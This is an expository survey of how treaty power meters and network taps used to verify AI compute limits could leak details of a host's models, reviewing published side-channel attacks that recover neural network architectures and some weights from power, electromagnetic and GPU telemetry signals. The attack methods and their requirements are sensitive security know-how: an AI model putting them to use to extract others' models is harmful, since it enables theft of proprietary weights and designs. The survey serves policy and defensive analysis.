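# What treaty power and network meters could reveal about AI models

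## What treaty meters would measure, and what a host fears they would disclose

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could cap the computing used to train a model, or require its parties to test powerful models before deploying them widely. Rival states would want to check each other's compliance, and a small technical literature covers how they could. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review tools ranging from physical inspections to special circuits on chips, and judge that the vast majority still need years of research. Some proposals would place power meters, electromagnetic sensors and taps on network cables inside the data centers where companies train and run their models.

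Allowing meters into a data center is risky because a computer's power use varies with the work it does. A meter that shows whether a state obeys a rule may also show how its companies build their models. Below, the *host* is the state or company whose data center contains the meters, and the *verifier* is the party or agency that reads them to check compliance.

### Declaring and checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops a verification scheme for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. The host first declares which computing clusters it owns and what it used them for. The record of use is extremely sensitive because it includes model weights, training code and data.

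No host would hand that declaration to a rival, so it would go into what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides secure. The cluster can take in a lot of information but release very little, ideally only a finding of whether the host complied. Inside it, the verifier could re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared work and check whether the results match, without anyone on its side seeing the models, data or code.

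Re-running the declared work can confirm that it is genuine, but not that the same chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, the verifier would total the computing that the known clusters performed and compare it with the total the host declared. This procedure, known as compute accounting, is the main purpose of the meters.

The scheme has six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The instruments make up two of them, and the others are security features inside the chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Separate instruments are attractive because engineers can fit them to chips already in use and buy them from suppliers the verifier trusts, whereas an on-chip feature is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker.

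### What the chips are doing

An accelerator, such as NVIDIA's H200 graphics processing unit (GPU), is a chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behavior afterwards.

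Training proceeds in iterations. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the network and compute an error score from its output. In the backward pass, they compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change that error. A program called the optimizer then updates the weights. When many accelerators hold copies of the same model, each computes gradients on its own share of the batch, and they add these together before the update in an exchange called an all-reduce.

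Inference is the use of a trained model and needs only the forward pass. For a language model, it has two phases. Prefill processes the user's prompt, and decode then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Training and inference draw power differently. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a large training run as a cycle that repeats about once a second. Power is high while the chips do the forward and backward passes, and low while they exchange gradients. The number of iterations per second, called the run's *cadence*, sets how often the power rises and falls. In the paper's model, inference has no such regular cycle, because serving software adds and removes requests at every step.

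Power draw is a *side channel*, a physical by-product of computing that carries information about the computation. Other side channels include radio emissions and message timing.

### Meters for counting compute

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do compute accounting with analog sensors, and they demand increasing detail from the meter.

The simplest counts chip-hours. The verifier takes the declared operations and asks how long the chips would have needed for them:

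chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the workload achieves. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and the host declares 10^24 operations at 40 percent utilization. That work would take about 694,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 1,000 chips active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, then about 26,000 chip-hours (3.5 percent) are unexplained. This comparison needs only a meter that shows whether each server is busy. The declared 40 percent is the weak point because utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the workload, hardware and software, so the verifier has to estimate what an efficient operator would have achieved.

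A second method estimates total operations from energy use. The verifier multiplies measured power by the operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and sums over time. This requires a model of how the chip's efficiency changes with the kind of work and the temperature.

The third compares the detailed shape of the readings, the workload's physical signature, with what the declared workload should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a version of this on a single H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the chip's supply cable, recorded permitted work (decode, prefill and idling), and fitted a detector that flags anything unlike the recordings. When he left prefill out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged every five-second window of prefill as undeclared. It could therefore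 distinguish prefill from decode, two phases of serving the same model, using only the supply current.

That result is awkward for a host. The signature check works because a trace (a series of readings from one meter over time) is specific to the work being done, and the verifier must hold reference traces of the host's workloads to run the check.

A verifier needs less information to check only whether a workload is training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded seventeen openly available language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads on one H200. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It must therefore have used features that many models share, which suggests that a verifier could detect training without identifying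 the model, although the probe would still record the identifying detail.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. Baker and colleagues propose taps that would log random samples of the data itself, including kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator. Analysis would then test whether the cluster ran only the declared code. One approach is to reconstruct the high-level code from the kernels and the data going in and out. Baker and colleagues call this analysis an unsolved problem, but if it succeeded, the log would by design contain enough to rebuild the host's software.

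Tapping the links between individual accelerators would require someone to redesign proprietary hardware that carries terabytes a second. Links between servers carry something like 100 gigabytes a second and use more open standards, but a tap there would show less of the computation. At these speeds, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in between about a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would keep random samples instead. Encrypted traffic would be useless to the verifier unless the host shared its keys, and the proposal would confine those keys to chips that the host oversees. A tap that kept only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, would be much less of a threat to the host.

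### Where the instruments would sit

The table sets out the possible measuring points. Sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz).

| Measuring point | What the instrument reads | Typical sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Board: the supply of one accelerator | Current into one chip | About 200,000 Hz in Kimpson's tests, 10 million Hz in those of Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Rack: the supply of one cabinet of servers | Combined power of its chips and other equipment | About 10 Hz, as Kimpson and colleagues expect |
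| Facility: the supply of the whole site | Power of all machines, plus cooling and other overhead | About 10 Hz, on the same expectation |
| Links between chips | Samples of the data itself | No fixed rate; the link carries terabytes per second |
| Links between servers | Samples of the data itself | No fixed rate; the link carries about 100 gigabytes per second |
| Site boundary | Volume and timing of traffic in and out | Byte counts, which network operators usually collect every few seconds to every few minutes |

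A meter can recover a repeating pattern without ambiguity only if the pattern repeats at less than half the sampling rate. A 10 Hz meter can therefore recover patterns slower than five cycles a second, including a training cadence of about one cycle a second. Kimpson and colleagues' detector for this cadence needs at least two readings a second, each averaging over no more than half a second. They tested it on simulated power traces, so its performance at a real site is unknown.

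Both single-chip experiments used the same model of board probe, which responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 Hz. It captures fine detail about the computation, but it does not register the steady level of current, so it could not by itself measure total energy use the way an electricity meter does.

Nobody has settled which of these points a treaty would use. Kimpson and colleagues think that realistic agreements would rarely put meters inside servers, because rack or facility meters are easier to retrofit and to secure against tampering. Baker and colleagues point out that measuring closer to the chip gives smaller errors, since the verifier no longer has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. But it requires thousands of sensors and possibly a redesign of the server. A verifier that wants a more accurate count therefore has a legitimate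 reason to ask for meters close to the chip, which is the placement that exposes the host most.

### The leakage question

*Leakage* is anything the verifier learns from the readings beyond whether the host is complying with the treaty. The question is how much a verifier could learn about the host's models and methods when the host complies, the verifier collects the readings lawfully, and the instruments work as both sides agreed.

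A host that joins the agreement accepts that the verifier will learn some things. If the rule limits training to a certain number of operations, for example, the verifier will learn whether the host stayed under the limit. Anything more the verifier learns is leakage. Some leakage does no harm, because the verifier could have learned the same thing from satellite images, public filings, published papers or using the model. *Added leakage* is the part that the verifier could not have learned from those sources.

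Suppose a host's filings with the electricity grid give its site a 100-megawatt connection. A meter that reports a monthly average of 90 megawatts adds almost no leakage, because the verifier could have guessed roughly that figure from the filings. If the same meter reported ten times a second and showed power rising and falling every 0.9 seconds, the added leakage would be the length of one training iteration, which the verifier could not get from filings or satellite images.

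In information-theoretic terms, leakage is I(S; T | C), where S is the secret, T is the trace, and C is the answer to the compliance question. It is the number of bits the trace reveals about the secret to someone who already knows the compliance answer. Added leakage is I(S; T | C, P), where P is whatever the verifier can find out elsewhere. Public knowledge can lower or raise this figure. A published architecture leaves nothing for the meter to reveal on that point, but a published data sheet for the chip can make an otherwise opaque trace readable.

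Hidden implants are the first of three problems that are easy to confuse with this one. Baker and colleagues warn that a meter or tap could contain secret functions for espionage or sabotage. Their remedies include open designs that both sides vet, physical scans of the devices, and limits on what the devices can transmit. These remedies don't prevent leakage, because a meter with no hidden functions still produces a revealing trace. Their scheme comes closest to addressing leakage by letting only mutually secured computers analyze the readings. The host has the most reason to fear leakage when the verifier's own analysts hold the trace.

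Slow meters output too little data for anyone to steal a large model's full weights from their readings. At two bytes a reading, a 10 Hz meter produces about 1.7 megabytes a day. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and the meter would need more than 300 years to output that much data. A fast board probe produces 200 gigabytes in under three hours, so data volume doesn't rule out theft in the same way, though most of that output would be noise or repetition. A tap on the links between accelerators can pick up weights directly.

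Most experiments in this field study the last of these, a host that hides forbidden work. Here the host complies and wants to prove it without revealing anything else.

### Two starting positions

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that coarse readings do not reveal the host's secrets. Once a second, they sample nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its server. They call these signals "content-agnostic" because reading them requires no access to weights, training data, hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for training) or application code. Gargiulo and Kulp also describe such telemetry as privacy-preserving.

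The claim about access is correct, but a verifier could still infer something about a model without opening any files. One of the nine counters shows memory in use, and a model's weights have to be in memory while it runs. Adding up that counter's readings across the chips that serve one copy of a model therefore gives an upper limit on the model's size. The limit may be well above the actual size, since serving software often reserves nearly all of a chip's memory at the start. Still, it would give the verifier some information about model size, which developers often keep private.

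Those who hold the opposing view cite computer security research, which includes published attacks that recover the architecture and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals. They argue that if an outsider can do this with an improvised sensor, a verifier with a permanent, authorized sensor should do at least as well.

It is doubtful that evidence from one accelerator carries over to a treaty meter. An attacker chooses where to put the sensor and how fast to sample, and usually measures a single chip. A treaty meter on a rack or a site would sample faster than the telemetry counters but far more slowly than a board probe, and it would report only the combined reading for many chips. The evidence applies only to the extent that the detail is still detectable in that combined reading.

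## How attackers recover a network's structure from one chip

Security researchers have been attacking neural networks through side channels since about 2018. Most of these attacks try to recover a network's *architecture*, meaning the number of layers and each layer's type and settings, such as its width. A few try to recover the weights.

### Why a trace carries structure

A network computes its layers in order because each layer works on the previous layer's output. A GPU breaks each layer into steps and runs each step as a separate kernel, which spreads one operation over many arithmetic units. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) explains why the boundaries between steps are visible in the current that the chip draws. All the units have to finish one step before any can start the next, so much of the chip briefly idles, and the current drops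 sharply before rising again.

Between two drops, the level and length of the signal depend on the step. A convolution, which slides small grids of weights called filters across an image, does a lot of arithmetic and keeps the chip busy for a relatively long time. An activation function, which changes each number separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero, does little arithmetic and ends quickly.

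Reads and writes to a GPU's memory also change the strength of the radio signal the GPU emits, as Xiao, Feng and colleagues show in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. They recorded a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The signal changed as the chip moved between attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

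An attacker can infer a layer's size mainly from how long its steps last. Maia and colleagues found that a larger batch of inputs makes the GPU draw more power only until all its cores are busy. After that, extra work makes the step longer, so a step may last twice as long because either the layer or the batch is twice as large. Their attack could find the order and types of the layers without knowing the batch size, but it needed the input size to work out the layers' dimensions. Xiao and colleagues instead trained their system on a range of input and batch sizes, and assumed the attacker knew neither.

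The signal in recordings like these reflects the kind of operation, not the numbers the chip multiplies. A cheap sensor can therefore reveal a network's architecture, but recovering its weights takes much finer measurements.

### From a trace to an architecture

Nearly all of these attacks start on hardware that the attacker controls. The attacker runs hundreds or thousands of networks with known architectures, records a trace of each, and logs which step ran at each moment. The attacker then trains a classifier on these labelled traces and uses it to identify the steps in an unknown network's trace.

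The attacker cuts the unknown trace into segments, labels each with a type of step, estimates the dimensions of each layer, and discards combinations that do not fit together.

Maia and colleagues segment and label the readings at the same time. Their classifier labels each reading with a step, and a run of readings with the same label forms a segment. It also uses the readings before and after each point, which helps because some steps usually follow others. Simple rules then correct obvious mistakes. For example, an activation function that appears to take longer than the convolution before it is probably an error.

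A second set of networks estimates a layer's dimensions from the duration of the layer's segment and the average signal level in several parts of that segment. These networks also use the same measurements for the following step, whose workload grows with the size of the layer's output.

These estimates contain errors, but the layers of a working network have to fit together, and that removes many of them. The output of one layer must have the size that the next layer expects. For a convolution, the sizes must also satisfy

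output size = ⌊(input size + 2 × padding − filter size) ÷ stride⌋ + 1

where padding is a border of blank pixels around the image, stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at a time, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose the input is 224 pixels wide, the filter 7 pixels wide, the stride 2 and the padding 3. The output must then be 112 pixels wide. If the estimate was 111.7, the attacker can correct it to 112. The next layer's input must be 112 as well, even if its own estimate was 114. Maia and colleagues let a solver find the whole numbers that satisfy all such constraints and lie closest to the original estimates.

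The same reasoning should work well on language models. A standard transformer repeats one block many times at the same width, so a few numbers describe the whole stack. A single trace therefore contains many noisy readings of each number.

### From microcontrollers to graphics cards

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) attacked two microcontrollers, small processors for embedded devices. For the simpler one, they opened the chip's package and held an electromagnetic probe close to it. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of five or six neurons each. The chip processed the neurons one after another, so the researchers could count them in the recorded signal. They identified the activation functions by how long each took to run. On the simpler chip, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero took about 6 microseconds, while softmax,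 which turns outputs into probabilities, took about 814.

The researchers also recovered weights, using a standard method for stealing encryption keys. Loading a number with more 1 bits takes more power on these chips. For each possible value of a weight, the researchers predicted how many 1 bits there would be in the product of that value and a known input. They compared these predictions with about a thousand measurements, and the value that fitted best was usually within 0.01 of the true weight.

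A GPU does thousands of multiplications at once, so isolating one is much harder. Maia and colleagues therefore tried to recover only the architecture. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. After training on 500 networks, their classifier assigned 96.8 percent of readings to the right step. It did best on convolutions, which produced most of the readings, and poorly on some rare or very short steps.

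The attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Its error rate for each network was the number of corrections needed to fix the recovered sequence, divided by the length of the true one. The average over all 64 was 0.118. Since 40 networks needed no corrections, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three steps, so when the attack wasn't exact, its errors tended to be substantial.

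Maia and colleagues also retrained the recovered networks and found that they classified images about as well as the originals. But a good score does not prove that the architectures match. A recovered version of AlexNet, an early image network, scored about 85 percent, compared with about 82 percent for the original.

### Slower sensors

The sampling rate limits how much detail any of these methods can use. According to Xiao and colleagues, ResNet-101, an image network with about a hundred layers, takes around 0.1 seconds to run on a high-end GPU, so an average layer takes about a millisecond. Maia and colleagues' sensor would take about 47 readings per layer, while a 10 Hz rack meter would take one reading for the whole network.

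*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of a network's structure an attacker could recover from a thousand readings a second. The attack used software on the same machine as the target network to read the energy counters built into Intel processors, so it needed no sensor. At this rate, the boundaries between layers were no longer clear, and Maia and colleagues' published code did much worse than *DeepTheft*'s own method.

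Gao and colleagues made up for the lost detail with more training data, using 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures. They then tested the system on 1,152 architectures that were not in the training data. Using one trace of each network, it recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75 percent accuracy and scored 99.60 percent on the layer settings.

Part of their method relies on a layer's segment of the trace growing roughly in proportion to the layer's computation, a relationship that also matters for slower meters. An attacker can estimate the computation from the segment and use it to work out the number of filters. For example, in a convolution with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels (stacked grids of input values) and an output of 56 by 56 positions, each filter needs 56 × 56 × 3 × 3 × 64, or about 1.8 million, multiplications. If the attacker estimates a total of 231 million multiplications,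 the layer has 128 filters.

These results show that a trace can contain recoverable detail even when a person cannot see it. They come from general-purpose processors, which usually run neural networks more slowly than GPUs do and so give a slow sensor more readings per layer. A thousand readings a second might not be enough on a GPU.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took as few as seven readings a second, slightly below the rate Kimpson and colleagues expect from rack meters. They read a GPU's built-in power and temperature sensors through NVIDIA's standard software, which required no special privileges. They first tried small translation models on a laptop GPU. Each has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Power rose to about 6 watts during encoding and then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder produced each word.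 Models with more layers drew more power and showed more steps.

The main tests ran on an A40, a data-center GPU, and used two-minute traces of about 840 readings each. The targets included eight published language models and eight published vision models. The classifier identified the right model family for 95 percent of the language traces and 91 percent of the vision traces. Chaudhuri and colleagues also report 100 percent accuracy in classifying settings such as the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer).

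Seven readings a second are too few to follow the individual layers of a fast network. The classifier had an easier task, which was to match each trace to one of the models it was trained on. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 traces of each model, trained the classifier on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They also let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording. These tests show that the attack can pick a known model from a list, but not that it could work out the design of a new one.

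Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that slow telemetry is harmless. Power and temperature are two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari call content-agnostic, although they sample them once a second rather than seven times. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues in response that operators should disable this telemetry for more security-sensitive uses.

### Reading a chip from a distance

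Xiao and colleagues presented their attack, ModelSpy, at a security conference in February 2026. They placed a radio antenna one meter from a computer with a consumer GPU and recorded 8 million readings a second, then filtered out noise and reduced the data to 10,000 readings a second. They trained ModelSpy partly on internal logs of memory activity, which are easier to collect and label than radio recordings.

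ModelSpy assigned 97.6 percent of readings to the right type of layer and got 94.0 percent of the layer settings right in tests on 260 unseen architectures and five GPU models. The first figure counts readings, so layers that run longer count for more. The recovered layer sequences still needed about one correction for every seven layers.

Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as effective up to six meters, but the 97.6 percent comes from tests at one meter. Accuracy on layer types was about 87 percent at five meters and 42 percent at seven. Walls made little difference. Even through concrete, the system got 86 percent of the layer settings right, compared with 88 percent in the same test without a wall.

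In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks on devices. Without training a classifier in advance, they used an electromagnetic probe to recover the network one layer at a time, comparing the chip's signal with recordings of candidate layers on an identical chip. They report 99.91 percent accuracy, and their method also works on networks they had not seen before.

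### Weights and language models

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) returned to the harder task of recovering weights. It targeted tensor cores, the units in modern NVIDIA GPUs that multiply matrices. Attacks that predict the power of one multiplication struggle here because a GPU runs its operations in groups of 32. Horvath and colleagues instead predicted the combined power of all operations in a group that use the same weight.

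Attackers placed a probe directly over the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. This typically took a few hundred thousand traces or fewer, compared with millions for an earlier method. They already knew the network's architecture and chose its inputs so that each measurement depended on a single unknown weight.

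They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. At 25 centimeters, the signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, because each token requires one pass through the network. Larger batches took visibly longer. A verifier with readings like these could learn how heavily a host uses its models, even if the readings revealed nothing about their design.

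The evidence on the language model's weights is much weaker. Horvath and colleagues tried to find one weight in each of three matrices from one meter away, through a pane of glass. They assumed they already knew the seven neighboring weights, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They conclude that weights affect the signal at this distance, but that exploiting this is not yet practical.

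The table compares the attacks. All of them observed networks during inference.

| Attack | Device | Sensor, distance and readings per second | Models tested | What it recovered | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | Electromagnetic probe close to the chip, with an oscilloscope | Fully connected networks with up to three hidden layers | Layers, neurons, activation functions and weights | Known inputs |
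| Maia and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs | Magnetic sensor millimeters from the power cable; 47,000 | Random networks and standard image networks | Sequence of steps and layer settings; exact sequence for 40 of 64 | Input size; the same GPU model and software for best results |
| Gao and colleagues | Intel processors | Built-in energy counters; 1,000 | 1,152 unseen architectures | Sequence of layers and layer settings | Software on the same machine; training traces from 10,000 architectures |
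| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Electromagnetic probe close to the chip | Networks including previously unseen ones | Layer types and settings | An identical chip for comparison |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | GTX 1660 Ti and A40 GPUs | Built-in power and temperature sensors; 7 | Custom transformers and 16 published models | Model family, number of layers and attention heads | Access to the GPU's readings; earlier traces of the same models |
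| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Antenna at up to 7 meters; 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | 260 unseen architectures | Layer types and settings | Familiar layer types; the same GPU model and software library for best results |
| Horvath and colleagues, near the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | Electromagnetic probe over the chip; 20 billion | Two-layer image network | All 288 weights of the first layer | Architecture and chosen inputs |
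| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | RTX 4090 GPU | Antenna at 25 centimeters and 1 meter; 4 million | Llama 3.2 1B | Token count, effect of batch size, and weak evidence about single weights | For the weights: architecture, inputs and seven neighboring weights |

### What the attacks depended on

In most of these tests, the target network ran alone on the device. When Maia and colleagues added unrelated work to the same GPU, their classifier tolerated light background activity, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent once that work used about half of the GPU's capacity. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that their attack still worked with other processes running, though it only had to choose among known models.

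The attackers also needed similar hardware and software for calibration. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another, accuracy on layer types averaged 70.5 percent. A system trained on networks running in PyTorch, a common programming library, scored 97 percent on other PyTorch networks but only 67 percent on networks running in TensorFlow, another library. The two libraries can run the same layer with different kernels, which leave different traces.

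A verifier could often buy the same chip as the host but might not have the host's software, so a developer that writes its own kernels would have some protection. Maia and colleagues list unusual software as a possible defense. A signature check like Kimpson's would remove this protection because it relies on reference traces of the host's own workloads.

A verifier could also learn only a limited amount about new designs. Xiao and colleagues' system can reconstruct unfamiliar networks, but only if their layer types and settings appeared in its training data. It has trouble with filters of an even width, for instance, because its training networks had none. Maia and colleagues' method assumes that layers follow one another in a line, so it cannot handle complicated branches. A host's most valuable secret might be a new type of layer, which these classifiers would probably mislabel. But if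 the host uses a familiar design, its secrets are mostly numbers such as depth and width, which the attacks estimate well.

A treaty that limits training would also meter training runs, which these researchers did not attack. The backward pass and weight updates would complicate the trace. But training repeats the same steps in every iteration, and Maia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could combine the repetitions to get a more accurate result, though they did not test this.

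The evidence is also limited by model size, since even the largest models on Chaudhuri and colleagues' list of published language models have only about 3 billion weights. The H200 recordings by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp bring the evidence closer to current data-center hardware, but their classifiers only identify the kind of work a chip is doing and do not reconstruct a network's architecture.

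### Models split over several chips

Developers usually spread a large language model over several chips, and none of the attacks in the table recovered a model that ran this way. Maia and colleagues tested computers with several GPUs, but only to check that they could pick out one card's signal, which they could as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimeters apart. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use several antennas to separate the signals of GPUs that share a model, but they leave testing this to future work.

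How much one chip would reveal depends on how the developer divides the model among chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a group of consecutive layers. If a model has 80 identical blocks spread evenly over 8 chips, a sensor on one chip would record the activity of 10 blocks. An attacker could estimate the width of a block from the recording, but would need to know the number of chips to calculate the model's total depth.

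In tensor parallelism, each chip computes a slice of every layer. A sensor on one of 8 chips might observe all 80 blocks, but a matrix with 16,384 columns would look as if it had 2,048. The attacker would get the depth directly but would need the number of chips to calculate the width. Large models often combine both methods. The chips also pause to exchange data, which would add segments that the classifiers in these studies did not have to recognize.

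These obstacles would matter less to a verifier with a synchronized meter on every board, since the verifier could in principle match the slices and reassemble the model. With only a rack or facility meter, it would first have to separate the chips' signals.

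## What remains when thousands of accelerators share one meter

When a rack or facility meter combines the traces of many chips, some of the detail in each trace cancels out. Which detail survives depends mainly on how fast it changes and whether the chips change together.

### The detail on one board

Gargiulo and Kulp give the best picture of what a board's supply current contains. They made 930 five-second recordings on their H200, using language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. A trial at 100 million readings a second showed little activity above 1 million Hz, and frequencies above 20,000 Hz held less than 1.5 percent of the signal's energy in every phase of the work. The phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The weight update stood out for its steadier current, probably because the chip is waiting for its memory.

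Slower sampling therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. When they cut the rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy in classifying work as training, inference or other fell from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. Always guessing the most common class would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

This result can't be assumed to hold for a rack meter. Even the reduced sampling rate is 3,800 times that of a 10 Hz meter. The probe's range starts at 34 Hz and the meter's ends at 5 Hz, so they record no frequencies in common. Several of the classifier's features measure how strongly the current fluctuates within successive 2-millisecond frames, and a meter that averages the current over a tenth of a second smooths those fluctuations away.

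Kimpson made much longer recordings, 23.4 hours in 62 runs. He tested his detector on recordings from one day, using a reference he had recorded on other days. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows. When he ran it continuously, it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The signature was therefore stable enough for a verifier to recognize on another day. But every AI workload used the same 8-layer model on the same chip, so the experiment cannot show whether two similar models leave different signatures.

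### How swings add up

Suppose N boards share a meter. The power of each board fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between any two boards is ρ. The standard deviation of the total is then

total swing = σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

If the boards rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and the total swing is N × σ. If they fluctuate independently, ρ is 0 and the total swing is √N × σ, because peaks on some boards partly offset troughs on others.

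If 10,000 boards each swing by 100 watts, their total power draw swings by 1 megawatt when they are synchronized and by 10 kilowatts when they are independent. At an average of 700 watts per board, the group draws 7 megawatts, so these swings are 14 percent and 0.14 percent of the total. In a group this large, even a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between boards raises the swing to about 100 kilowatts, ten times the independent figure.

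The power draw of chips in a training run tends to rise and fall together, because no chip can start the next iteration until all of them have exchanged gradients. Chips that serve users don't have to wait for one another in this way. Kimpson and colleagues therefore expect the training cycle to grow in proportion to the number of chips, and the fluctuations of independent copies of a served model to grow with the square root of the number of copies. They also expect square-root growth for a slow oscillation they measured on a single A100, an older NVIDIA data-center GPU. The card's own power management caused this oscillation, which repeated about every two to three seconds. Across 10,000 cards, it would shrink a hundredfold relative to the training cycle.

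The single-chip attacks all observed inference. Copies of a served model handle different requests at different times, so the fluctuations in power those attacks relied on are mostly independent between copies. For 1,000 copies, these fluctuations as a share of total power would be about a thirtieth of what they are for one. The total would still follow users' demand over the day, since a busy hour affects all the copies together.

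### Why the layers disappear

Suppose each iteration of a training run lasts one second, and a third of that time goes to a forward pass through 100 layers. Each layer then lasts 3.3 milliseconds, so the rise and fall in power from one layer to the next repeats 300 times a second. A meter would have to take at least 600 readings a second to recover this pattern. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, so each layer lasts about twice as long and the meter could take readings about half as often.

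Developers often split each chip's share of the batch into *micro-batches*, which the chip processes one after another before a single weight update. This saves memory but shortens the time spent on each layer. With eight micro-batches in the same second, each forward pass takes 42 milliseconds and each layer takes 0.42 milliseconds. A meter would then need to take at least 4,800 readings a second. During forward passes, a 10 Hz meter would take one reading for every 30 layers without micro-batches, and one for every 240 with them.

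Training repeats the same steps, which may offer a way around this limit. If every iteration were identical, a slow meter could measure a slightly different moment of each one and build up a detailed picture over thousands of iterations, as some oscilloscopes do. But each reading would have to capture an instant, not an average over a tenth of a second, and the verifier would have to know to within about a millisecond where in the iteration each reading fell.

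Real iterations are probably too irregular for that. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model the cadence as varying by about 10 percent from one iteration to the next. For a one-second iteration, this is about 100 milliseconds, or 30 layers. They based the figure on variation in GPU utilization, not on timed iterations, so a well-run cluster could be steadier, but it would need to be about a hundred times so. The verifier could try to line up the iterations by the drop in power at the end of each one, but a 10 Hz meter locates that drop only to within roughly a tenth of a second.

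Summing creates a separate obstacle, which a faster meter would not remove. Boards that hold copies of the same model have to wait for one another only when they exchange gradients, so they can drift a few milliseconds apart in between. That hardly affects a one-second cycle, but it is as long as a whole layer. If the boards' timing offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s seconds, the share of a pattern with frequency f that still adds up in step is

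share in step = exp(−2π²f²s²)

If s is 2 milliseconds, 99.99 percent of a 1 Hz cycle adds up in step, but less than 0.1 percent of a 300 Hz pattern does. If each of the 10,000 boards has a 20-watt layer pattern, the patterns would total 200 kilowatts with perfect timing. With the 2-millisecond offsets, they total about 2 kilowatts, or 0.03 percent of the group's 7 megawatts.

The faint remainder would still repeat 300 times a second. A fast and very precise meter might reveal how many layers the boards run per second, but it would not show how individual layers differ. Ko and Zhu likewise note that combining many GPUs suppresses high-frequency components.

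How well this protection works depends on how the developer divides the model. In tensor parallelism, the chips that share a layer exchange results within every layer, so they stay closely in step and their layer patterns add up almost fully. If such a group fills a whole server or rack, summing its power protects the host very little, and the host would have to rely on slow sampling and filtering by the power supplies.

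Pipeline parallelism gives more protection. Chips that hold different groups of layers work on different micro-batches at the same time, and some may be running a forward pass while others run a backward pass, which takes longer per layer. The meter's total then mixes different layers, and a verifier would have to separate them before measuring any of them.

### What the power supplies filter out

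Electricity reaches a chip through several stages, including transformers, backup supplies with batteries, rack power supplies, and regulators next to the processor. Some of these stages store a little energy, which evens out brief changes in demand before they reach a meter upstream.

The energy needed to fill a dip in power is the depth of the dip multiplied by its duration. In a rack that draws 100 kilowatts, a 20-kilowatt dip lasting 1 millisecond takes 20 joules to fill. An 80-kilowatt dip lasting 0.2 seconds takes 16,000 joules. Small capacitors can fill the short dip but would run out long before the longer one ended.

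*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that ordinary regulation circuits smooth out processor events shorter than a millisecond, and that conventional backup supplies store enough energy to keep racks running through a grid fault but were not designed to smooth out swings that last seconds.

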